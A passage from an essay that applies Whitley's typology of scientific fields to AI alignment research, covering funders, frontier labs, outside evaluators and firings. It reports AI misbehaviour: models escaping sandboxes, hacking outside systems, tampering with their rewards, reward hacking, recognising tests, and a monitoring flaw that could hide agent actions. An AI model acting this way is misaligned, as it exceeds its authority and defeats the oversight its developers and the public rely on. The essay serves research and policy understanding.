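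The evidence that money drove interest in interpretability is weaker. Open Philanthropy included model transparency in its 2025 funding call, but interpretability was already popular, so the call can at most have sustained that interest. Favaloro said that a lack of staff had limited technical safety grants, which makes it less likely that these grants drove the earlier growth. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, clearly directed philanthropic money to interpretability when he helped fund Timaeus, but $143,000 from four people was too little to influence the whole field.

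Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic might have given him a reason to favour the company, but it gave him no obvious reason to prefer interpretability to AI control or evaluations, which could be just as useful to Anthropic. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, he invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, and his stake was worth an estimated $500 million when the article was published. Tuna said they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest.

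Other explanations do not involve leaders or grants. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors, which no university department could afford. A student could still work on interpretability problems that need only a small public model. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe observe that students' demand for supervisors drew academics into the subject. This would also explain growth at universities, but not why the students wanted to study it.

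The explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| Grantmakers' money | Growth follows large grants, and is slower among researchers who do not need them |
| Anthropic's example | Growth follows Anthropic's papers, even among researchers without grants, and new work copies their methods |
| Cheap and concrete problems | Growth follows the release of small models and free tools, including in places with few ties to the funders |
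| Students' demand | Professors change topic after their applicants do |

Timing alone would not show that funding changed researchers' choices, because a grantmaker may back a topic that is about to become popular anyway. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant for interpretability with those who narrowly missed one. If most of those who missed out kept studying interpretability, money probably mattered little to their choice. If most moved to whatever the next funder preferred, Hendrycks would have a stronger case.

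Manifund's public database, Trace, already lists more than 4,900 AI safety grants, so someone could label the ones for interpretability and compare them with the number of interpretability papers published each year. The labelling would need care, because Manifund warns that AI systems assigned most of the existing subject tags. It also warns that some of the grant amounts are guesses. The database leaves out rejected applications, which only the funders could supply.

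Google DeepMind's turn away from ambitious interpretability in 2025 offers another test of why researchers choose their problems. If they mainly follow leaders, newcomers should have begun to favour pragmatic interpretability soon afterwards, especially those whom DeepMind's researchers mentor. If the problems themselves attract researchers, students should still be spending their spare time trying to work out what the parts of small models do.

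## How frontier labs affect what is studied and published

Frontier labs control access to the inside of their closed models, whose trained networks they keep private. A grant can pay an alignment researcher's salary, but it cannot get her that access. The labs also control many of the field's jobs, much of its computing power, and what their own researchers may publish. Some of the resulting dependence is on managers rather than colleagues, so it falls outside Whitley's two kinds of dependence.

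### Jobs, computing power, models and permission to publish

| What a lab controls | Who decides | What an outsider can do without it | Main effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Senior researchers assess candidates, and managers decide how many to hire | Work at a non-profit, university or government institute | Raises strategic dependence where senior researchers choose |
| Computing power | Managers, advised by researchers | Study small models or rent processors with a grant | Raises strategic dependence |
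| Closed models and their internals | The company, including its security and legal staff | Use the public version, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download | Raises functional dependence, and strategic dependence where researchers grant access |
| Permission to publish | Research leaders and policy, communications and legal staff | Publish freely, unless an access agreement forbids it | Lowers functional dependence across the field |

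A lab job often brings some of the other three things, and it pays well. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral stipend in late 2025 was roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

There seems to be no recent public count of alignment researchers at labs, non-profits and universities, so it is hard to say what share the labs employ. One indirect figure comes from Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI until October 2026, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. She said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition for slower AI development, and guessed that they made up about 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees. That implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000, but most of these people probably do not work on alignment.

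The non-profit METR produced at least eight reviews or investigations of labs' safety work between March and November 2026, according to its *Featured Research* and a later list of its updates. Five concerned Anthropic, two concerned OpenAI, and one covered four companies. Most of this work needed the companies' cooperation, so even a productive outside organization may depend heavily on the labs.

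Researchers compete for computing power much as astronomers compete for telescope time, and alignment researchers can lose that competition even inside a lab. When Jan Leike resigned as joint head of OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Transformer reports that some lab employees have little more access to it than academics do. Outsiders can also choose questions that need less computing power, such as those that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents studied on small models.

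Access to a closed model is harder to replace. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that almost nobody outside a lab could have run. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and is rewarded for success. Anthropic suspected that environments where a model can get the reward by cheating cause worse behaviour elsewhere. It collected 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat, and trained a large model on them.

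They then put the model into simulated versions of recent hacking incidents, where another language model generated the response to each action. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other organisations' simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

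An academic could repeat the experiment with an open-weight model and invented environments, but she could not show what real production environments do. To build on the result, she has to trust Anthropic, which is a form of functional dependence. The comparison is good evidence that training on these environments can cause serious misbehaviour. Anthropic also concludes that its own work on cheating is a major reason its released models are unlikely to behave more dangerously. This conclusion is harder to establish, and outsiders have few ways to check it.

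Restrictions on publication reduce functional dependence because researchers cannot build on results they have never seen. Two labs may run the same experiment without knowing it. The restrictions also give non-researchers some influence over reputations.

### Working for an employer and for a reputation

Most scientists work both for an employer and for a reputation. The employer directs the research to the extent that managers, rather than scientists seeking their colleagues' recognition, choose the problems and decide who may see the results. A drug company can hire respected chemists and let them publish enough to keep their reputations, but still decide which diseases they study. Publication allows work done for an employer to also earn a scientist a reputation. Koch and Peterson quote the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's view that scientists tend to have no audience except the researchers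 most capable of judging them. Those researchers could hardly judge work that an employer kept secret.

Lab researchers publish a great deal, so reputation matters to them. But former employees say that labs increasingly direct their researchers' work. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspected that this would be harder now. Companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products.

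Another former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigour. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since they saw little point in spending months on work the company might not let them publish. A former researcher at the company said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If these accounts are accurate, reviewers who never judge the science can influence which problems researchers choose, much as a funder can influence what applicants propose before it rejects any proposal.

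This testimony is anonymous and concerns one company. Transformer published it in late 2025, and labs have released embarrassing findings since. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that it had accidentally trained some models on their own chains of thought, and that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed environments. In a later assessment of its models' hacking incidents, Anthropic added that its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe. But it had already disclosed the incidents and needed to explain them, so these admissions are weak evidence of how a lab would treat an unwelcome paper that no one outside the lab expected.

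Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is much better than the second from the public's point of view, but a researcher whose paper stays private misses out on the same reputation either way.

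In autumn 2026, a dispute arose at OpenAI over conversations with outsiders. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports both sides. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had led a 2025 paper on why developers should preserve their ability to monitor models' chains of thought, with co-authors including Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In summer 2026, employees at some AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. A researcher at Redwood Research drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one, and he said the company authorised him to discuss it with the Redwood researcher.

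In September a news site reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started a leak investigation and asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their phones. Security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company fired all three on 1 October. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they were accused of mishandling.

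OpenAI has not published enough detail for an outsider to decide between these accounts. In both, managers decided which outside colleagues the researchers could talk to and how. Researchers in a reputational organisation need such conversations to learn what others are working on and what they would find useful. OpenAI's research leaders agreed with the three that keeping models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, so the three researchers' standing in the field helped them win that argument, although it did not protect their jobs.

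The effect on other employees may matter more. The three wrote in an open letter, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, that the firings were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but employees who do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong would have good reason to be cautious.

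### The pauses and reassignments of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies then stopped some of their work, but Anthropic had already made several of its largest changes.

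| When in 2026 | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Undid three days of training on a new model after signs of reward hacking |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month |
| From early April | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers to safeguards and security |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
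| August | OpenAI | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and internal use of its most capable models |

Both Anthropic and Fortune (2026) date the start of Anthropic's reassignment of engineers to April, before the summer's pauses. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the two together, so the reassignment can be mistaken for a response to the pauses. Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using far more autonomous agents than before.

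The reassignment is a clear case of an employer directing its researchers' work. The security team led an effort "superseding other work (including research) where necessary", and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Most teams had done so by early summer. No grantmaker or respected colleague could have moved that many people so quickly. A researcher who spent those months securing computing clusters may have had little to show colleagues elsewhere, but her employer had good reason to value the work.

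Alignment researchers' ideas nevertheless influenced what Anthropic treated as a problem. The company tries not to train on a model's chain of thought, because doing so might teach the model to hide its real reasoning. One reason for the April freeze was the discovery that the company had done such training by accident. During the freeze, staff flagged problems, including reward hacking, in more than 10 per cent of the environments then in use. Managers could order staff to look for defects, but they relied partly on concepts from alignment research to define them.

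Anthropic later acknowledged that the centrally directed work that spring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The July incidents happened in an outside company's test environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, so they may have treated the systems they attacked as simulated.

The pauses also affected outsiders. When Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations, which test a model's ability to hack, evaluators could not keep testing unreleased models, whatever their own priorities. Anthropic had restarted these evaluations by the end of August, with conditions. Evaluators must normally use a sandbox without internet access, have the model try to escape from it before the test, confirm that the task is solvable, state in the prompt what is out of bounds, and monitor the model in real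 time. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that the company that owns the object of study set some of the field's standards of competence, which in Whitley's theory researchers set for one another.

OpenAI's two pauses were short. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the first on 18 August. While many projects waited to move to more secure systems, OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. Managers can therefore rank alignment above other research when they want to, although this ranking set the order in which projects restarted, not the resources each would receive.

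The second pause followed an incident in which a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems, and it fixed the previously unknown software flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October, but outsiders learned of it about three weeks later, since The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October.

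Some of the new monitoring will probably outlast the pauses. Fortune describes an OpenAI system meant to alert security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the work automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

Managers made these decisions, but the incidents changed their view of what was urgent. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Employees had also signed the petition that Wang mentioned, and the heads of both companies endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within one company, which that company can order, from pacing across the industry,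 which needs coordination with governments and rivals. Employees' collective reputation seems to have helped put industry-wide pacing on the agenda, but it could not bring it about.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI had already supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for a study of the risks from agents that the companies used themselves. Embedded evaluators would be able to observe the companies' work for longer and more closely than these earlier evaluators could.

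Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give METR such access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic may require redactions, which they can dispute in public. METR has the highest level, with similar publication rights and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, starts at the lowest level.

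OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research (which studies scheming), Transluce (a non-profit that investigates the behaviour of AI systems) and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

| Evaluator and lab | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess and report on risks | Six people; no access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information |
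| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Look for models that subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold some information |
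| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models during training | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics said that OpenAI had not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. When an employee approaches Apollo's team without being on OpenAI's approved list, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and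 that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors can examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's description of the restrictions largely agrees with other accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks the terms fall short of the September pledge, but he welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to work with them.

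The evaluators' published work gives some reason to take them seriously. In a pilot earlier in 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and reported them in October. OpenAI redacted some findings and said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, although METR and Redwood had not verified this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers an exercise with four companies, METR declared that, except where it said otherwise, the redacted material contained nothing else important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how much a company's redactions matter without seeing what was removed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)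 treats a similar right, to explain the limits of its work publicly, as an essential condition.

Evaluators still depend on companies for access. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free use of their models. Companies also choose their evaluators and can choose others next time. This dependence is strongest for organisations at the lowest level. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after its current review, so SecureBio has to satisfy the company it is reviewing to gain more independence from it. METR is in a stronger position because several labs want its approval, and either of these two labs would attract suspicion if METR withdrew.

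Limits on what researchers can study may be harder to overcome than limits on what they can publish. METR's staff at Anthropic cannot see model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak. But the fired OpenAI researchers were worried about architectures, because a new one might make a model's reasoning unreadable. Apollo can test at OpenAI whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, so it can notice if reasoning becomes harder to read. An evaluator who cannot see the architecture would have more trouble explaining the change or warning that the next model will be worse.

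### Open models, government institutes and fellowships

Open-weight models give outsiders the most independence. Once a researcher has downloaded one, she can examine its activations, retrain it and publish what she finds, and the developer cannot take the model back. But companies decide which models to release, and researchers cannot assume that findings from a small open model also hold for a more capable closed one. Koch and Peterson expect academics to rely increasingly on industry to build large models, and academics who download open models still depend on companies to build them.

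Government institutes have their own money and staff, so their researchers do not need a lab's approval to keep their jobs. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the report did not reflect well on its own precautions either. It could publish findings awkward for Anthropic, but it still relied on Anthropic for a version of the model without the usual safeguards. A legal right of access would reduce this dependence more than extra funding would. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes external evaluation, whereas the White House accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary.

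Fellowships spread skills more than they spread control. Anthropic's fellowship gives people outside the company a stipend, computing power and a staff mentor for several months. A fellow who publishes a good paper gains a reputation that makes her less dependent on any one employer. But she depends on her mentor's opinion, much as a MATS student does, and her mentor works for the lab. That dependence should weaken as she publishes more.

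### Whether the labs are separate centres

The leaders of rival schools in German psychology each had their own posts, students, methods and doctrine. Frontier labs likewise have separate jobs and resources. A researcher whom OpenAI rejects can apply to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the companies compete hard enough to hide their model designs from one another. But competition doesn't help researchers get access to a particular closed model, since only OpenAI, for example, can let them study Astra's internals.

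The labs have much less distinct doctrines. Leo Gao at OpenAI wants a complete understanding of networks, while Balesni and Korbak, who until recently worked for the same company, concentrated on monitoring what models write. Staff also move between labs, as Chris Olah and Neel Nanda did. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so employees can take their skills to a competitor even if they must leave documents behind.

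Frontier labs also share methods and results. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* includes the findings of a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models. Anthropic also released its auditing tool, Petri, for anyone to use. OpenAI published enough about the Hugging Face attack for Anthropic to imitate parts of it in the simulations for its deliberately misaligned model. METR now works inside both companies, which may make their standards for assessing risk more alike.

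The labs therefore look more like several employers of one research community than like rival schools. This gives established researchers some freedom, since they can change employers without learning a new doctrine. It may give less to a researcher whose approach most of that community rejects, because she would meet similar opinions at each lab. Following people whom one lab has turned down or dismissed could test this. If another lab hires them to continue the same work, the labs are separate centres, at least for jobs. If the others refuse because they trust the first lab's judgement, researchers face something closer to a single employer. Balesni, Korbak and Wang may be an early case, although they are too well known to be typical.

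Secrecy about model design could still make the labs' methods diverge. If one company's models stop writing out their reasoning while another's continue, a monitor that reads chains of thought may work only at the second company. Their alignment researchers would then have less to learn from each other, even if they still agreed about the dangers.

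## Which type fits alignment

Nobody seems to have published a study that places alignment research in Whitley's typology. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the combined evidence about methods, colleagues, funders and labs. A question mark means the other value would be almost as defensible.

| Kind of work | Technical uncertainty | Strategic uncertainty | Functional dependence | Strategic dependence | Type |
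|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical work outside the labs | High | High | Low | High? | Polycentric oligarchy |
| Empirical work in non-profits and universities | High? | High | Low? | High? | Polycentric oligarchy |
| Work inside frontier labs | High? | High? | Low? | Low? | Fragmented adhocracy |

Theorists are the easiest to rate. They disagree about what their theorems imply for real AI systems, and they can publish without using anyone else's experiments. Their strategic dependence is less clear, because a theorist with a secure post needs nobody's support, while one who lives on grants has to convince one of the few people who award them.

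The ratings for empirical researchers outside the labs are more doubtful. Technical uncertainty is fairly low in research on failures such as sycophancy, which have several accepted benchmarks, and functional dependence is fairly high within interpretability.

The labs are hardest to rate. Senior researchers help decide whom a lab hires and which projects get computing power, which suggests high strategic dependence. But experienced researchers can move to another lab or a non-profit, and many of the limits on their work come from managers. Whitley's strategic dependence covers only dependence on colleagues, so "low" seems slightly better. That rating makes the labs fragmented adhocracies, in which people work with little coordination. The label is odd for labs, where managers can move researchers to other work, because it covers researchers' relations with their colleagues and leaves out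 their employer.

### The case for fragmented adhocracy

Alignment researchers work on many loosely related problems, and nobody can stop a newcomer from adding another. For *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, Arb Research went through every alignment preprint on arXiv and every Alignment Forum post, and arranged about 800 links by research agenda. The list is probably still too short, because Arb tried to include early-stage work but admits that it mostly captured problems on which people can already write a paper.

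Alignment research is easy to enter. A student can read the main arguments online, download an open-weight model and post her results without anyone's permission. If other alignment researchers find the work dull, she can take it to machine learning academics, labs, grantmakers or governments.

Researchers also seem able to carry on when colleagues overlook them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) dropped an agenda called "Social-instinct AGI", under which the previous edition had listed one researcher's work. The researcher commented that this was fine, since nobody can cover everything, and linked to a plan for the coming year. The agenda then went back on the list. A young German psychologist whose professor stopped mentioning his work would have had more reason to worry. However, this is only one comment from someone with an established line of work, and a place on a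 list matters much less than a grant.

Alignment is a young field, but other fields give little reason to expect it to become less fragmented with age. Banville and Landry called information systems a fragmented adhocracy in *Can the field of MIS be disciplined?* (1989), and *Crisis in the IS Field?* (2003) described it the same way. The later article treated this as a possible sign of crisis, but researchers had evidently kept the field going in that state.

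The main weakness of this case is that it shows people can take part in alignment research, not that they can make a living at it. Strategic dependence concerns whose approval people need to keep working. Anyone can post on LessWrong, but few applicants to open funding rounds receive grants.

### The case for polycentric oligarchy

Alignment has had recognised leaders from the start. According to Transformer, the field grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in about 2000. Many of today's prominent researchers say his writings helped persuade them to join. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Russell, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah each attracted people who shared some of his assumptions about what makes alignment difficult and what kind of research would help.

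Few organisations can pay for alignment research, and few companies train frontier models. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, also paid for Arb Research's review, which newcomers may well consult to learn which agendas exist. Arb Research discloses this funding, and there is no sign that Coefficient influenced the contents.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* provides less direct evidence. It reports that alignment researchers accurately predicted which research directions their community as a whole considered promising, and that they generally thought current agendas did not cover the range of plausible approaches well. If researchers know what their colleagues value and still see important gaps, they may be avoiding approaches that their colleagues would not support, as one would expect if strategic dependence were high.

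But the gaps may exist because the missing approaches are too difficult, or because too few people are available to try them. Researchers can also know the general opinion without needing to please it, just as most voters can guess which party is ahead in the polls without having to support it. And researchers may know their colleagues' opinions less well on other subjects. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports that people the organisers talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood on a set of disputed issues. This was an impression from conversations, so it does not contradict AE Studio's result.

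The choice between the two types depends on strategic dependence, because the other three ratings are the same for both. The evidence for "low" comes mostly from established researchers, and the evidence for "high" mostly from newcomers. The newcomers' experience should probably count for more, because established researchers are the ones who managed to stay in the field. If people whose approach finds no support leave after a year or two, those who remain will seem free to disagree even if strategic dependence is high. "High" therefore seems a modestly better rating outside the labs. A record of what rejected applicants did next would be better evidence than another survey of current researchers.

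### Professional adhocracy

Empirical alignment researchers mostly use standard machine learning skills on a variety of problems, which seems to fit a professional adhocracy. Whitley put artificial intelligence in this type. An engineer who can train and test language models can probably move from product work to research on jailbreaks fairly easily, much as a molecular biologist can move from one disease to another.

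But a professional adhocracy also needs results that researchers interpret in the same way. Two alignment researchers can be equally good at training a probe on a model's activations and still disagree about what it detects. Strategic dependence is also low in a professional adhocracy, and it is doubtful that this is true for most newcomers to alignment.

The type fits best where researchers study failures that have accepted benchmarks. They need one another's benchmarks, outsiders can check whether a method improved the scores, and a good result may impress conference referees or a lab even if the researcher has no mentor's recommendation. Researchers still disagree about which failure matters most, so strategic uncertainty remains high. This part of the field could grow quickly now that AI agents can run many of its experiments cheaply.

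Funders could prevent this work from becoming a professional adhocracy. If a few grantmakers decided which failures deserved benchmarks and who could study them, strategic dependence would stay high, and the work would be a polycentric profession, as mathematics was in continental Europe. One could tell which type it is by checking whether people with excellent results but no contacts get jobs.

### Shared models and conflicting interpretations

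Empirical work may also fall outside Whitley's seven types because its functional dependence and technical uncertainty might both be high. Researchers share models, software and tests but interpret results differently.

Gläser and colleagues argue that researchers who study the same objects depend on one another strongly if each object supports only a few projects, or if the objects change often. Atoms support many projects and seldom change, so sharing them creates little dependence among atomic physicists. Alignment researchers share a small number of models that also support many experiments each, but labs release new models every few months, so a finding may be out of date before a colleague can use it. By this reasoning, sharing models should make alignment researchers more dependent on one another than sharing atoms makes atomic physicists.

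Much of this dependence is on the labs, because they decide when the models change. Alignment researchers depend on one another more through the tests they share. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to recognise Anthropic's alignment tests, anyone who had relied on similar tests had reason to doubt their results. Functional dependence on alignment colleagues still seems low overall, but someone who gave more weight to shared tests could reasonably rate it high.

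If technical uncertainty and functional dependence are both high in alignment, Whitley's stability argument implies that one of them will fall. Different parts of the field seem to be moving in different directions. Researchers who study sycophancy and jailbreaks have accepted common benchmarks, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team now relies less on sparse autoencoders. The field may therefore divide, with work on measurable failures moving towards low technical uncertainty and work on scheming or the inside of models moving towards low functional dependence.

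One could test Whitley's argument by giving several teams the same model and data each year and comparing their conclusions. If the conclusions became more alike, technical uncertainty would be falling. One could also count how often a paper's main conclusion depends on another team's finding, and a decline would show that functional dependence was falling. If both properties were clearly high and neither fell over about ten years, that would be evidence against Whitley's argument.

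The combination could last longer than Whitley would expect, because new models could raise new disputes as researchers settle the old ones. For example, researchers may agree on how to interpret tests of one model, then find that its successor recognises the tests or hides its reasoning.

### Changing one rating at a time

The next table starts from the ratings for empirical work outside the labs and changes the doubtful ones.

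| Change | Resulting type |
|---|---|
| None | Polycentric oligarchy |
| Strategic dependence becomes low | Fragmented adhocracy |
| Strategic uncertainty becomes low | Partitioned bureaucracy |
| Functional dependence becomes high | None that Whitley considers stable |
| Technical uncertainty becomes low | None that Whitley considers stable |
| Technical uncertainty becomes low and functional dependence high | Polycentric profession |
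| The same, and strategic dependence becomes low | Professional adhocracy |

Of the ratings in doubt, strategic dependence is the only one that would move alignment research into another stable type if it alone changed. Strategic uncertainty is not really in doubt, but a dominant funder could lower it by imposing a single ranking of problems, which would push the field towards a partitioned bureaucracy. Researchers' agreement on that ranking might last only as long as the funding, because they lack the shared mathematical theory that helps hold economics together.

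Work inside the labs would become a polycentric oligarchy if strategic dependence were high. If strategic uncertainty were low instead, the work would have a combination that Whitley rejects because nothing would keep researchers in agreement about priorities. Lab managers could keep them in agreement by telling them what to work on, so the combination may last in the labs even though it would not last among researchers who answered only to their colleagues.

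Several moderately doubtful ratings also make the overall label more doubtful than any one of them. Suppose an observer is 80 per cent confident in the ratings for technical uncertainty and functional dependence, which Whitley expects to go together, 90 per cent confident that strategic uncertainty is high, and 65 per cent confident that strategic dependence is high. If these judgements are independent, the probability of a polycentric oligarchy is

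0.80 × 0.90 × 0.65 ≈ 0.47

and the probability of a fragmented adhocracy is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.35, or about 0.25. The exact percentages are only for illustration. Someone can think polycentric oligarchy the most likely type and still think it slightly more likely than not that the label is wrong.

### Whether alignment is a reputational organisation

A more basic objection is that Whitley's typology applies to fields where colleagues control rewards, whereas in alignment employers and funders control them. His three conditions for a distinct scientific field give this objection some support, because alignment only partly meets each one.

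Reputations bring some of the important rewards, but grantmakers and managers make the final decisions. *Survey of AI safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, quotes a remark that most AI safety fellowships are internship programmes for the labs. If this is right, a newcomer's early reputation is largely a qualification for a company job.

Standards of competence are also incomplete. Researchers can tell whether someone's code works, but they disagree about what would show that a model is scheming, and Anthropic sets some of the rules for testing its own models. Alignment forums use plenty of technical vocabulary, but "deception" and "scheming" are ordinary words, so outsiders feel entitled to judge whether a model is deceiving or scheming.

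Other fields also meet the conditions only partly. Information systems researchers were in much the same position, and Banville and Landry could still learn something by placing their field in the typology. Automotive engineers have even less control over their funding, but Gläser and colleagues rate peer review's control over academic posts in automotive engineering as high, so engineers still need their colleagues' approval for an important part of their careers. Alignment researchers probably have more influence over funding than automotive engineers do, because grantmakers ask them for advice. Outside control also does not put a field beyond the scope of Whitley's theory, which uses such control to explain why a field belongs to one type rather than another.

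The objection is much stronger for the labs. Gläser suggests that the more researchers depend on their community's priorities, the harder it may be to redirect their work with policies that conflict with those priorities. But Anthropic's managers moved some researchers to safeguards and security work in spring 2026. This is an imperfect test, because many alignment researchers probably agreed that better security was urgent. A better test would be a lab ordering its researchers to work on something their colleagues thought pointless. If the researchers complied and stayed, that would show that their employer mattered more to them than their reputation.

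For researchers inside labs, the typology needs another property, namely how easily an employer can overrule colleagues' judgement. OpenAI's dismissal of three respected alignment researchers shows why this matters. The typology applies reasonably well to researchers outside the labs, because even a wealthy funder usually needs someone in the field to tell it whose work is good.

### Whether alignment is a field

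Alignment might instead be a specialty within machine learning. Most empirical alignment researchers use the models, methods and conferences of machine learning, and many could probably get ordinary machine learning jobs if alignment funding disappeared.

Whether alignment is a field or a specialty within machine learning is partly a dispute about words. Gläser and colleagues point out that sociologists have used "field", "specialty" and "community" alike for a group of researchers who interpret a shared body of knowledge, take their problems from it and add results that others in the group use. A specialty can therefore have its own place in Whitley's typology. Alignment also has its own training programmes, forum, funders and disputes, which most machine learning researchers can ignore. Its theorists, such as those in agent foundations, use very little from machine learning experiments.

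A harder problem is that the definition requires members to use one another's results, and alignment researchers seldom use findings from other agendas. They may belong to several specialties that share a worry, much as virologists and experts in hospital management may both fear a pandemic without belonging to the same field.

Alignment researchers share some knowledge across agendas. For example, Anthropic's interpretability work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests also mattered to evaluators who had no particular interest in interpretability. Alignment therefore counts as a field, but a loosely connected one, and a single rating for the whole field hides a lot of variation.

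Whether alignment counts as a separate field from machine learning matters most for classifying empirical researchers at universities. If they are only machine learning researchers, their dependence on standard models and methods counts as functional dependence on colleagues, and they look more like members of a professional adhocracy. A researcher who would return to ordinary machine learning if her alignment grant ended probably belongs to both fields.

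### Predictions about schools, conflict and control

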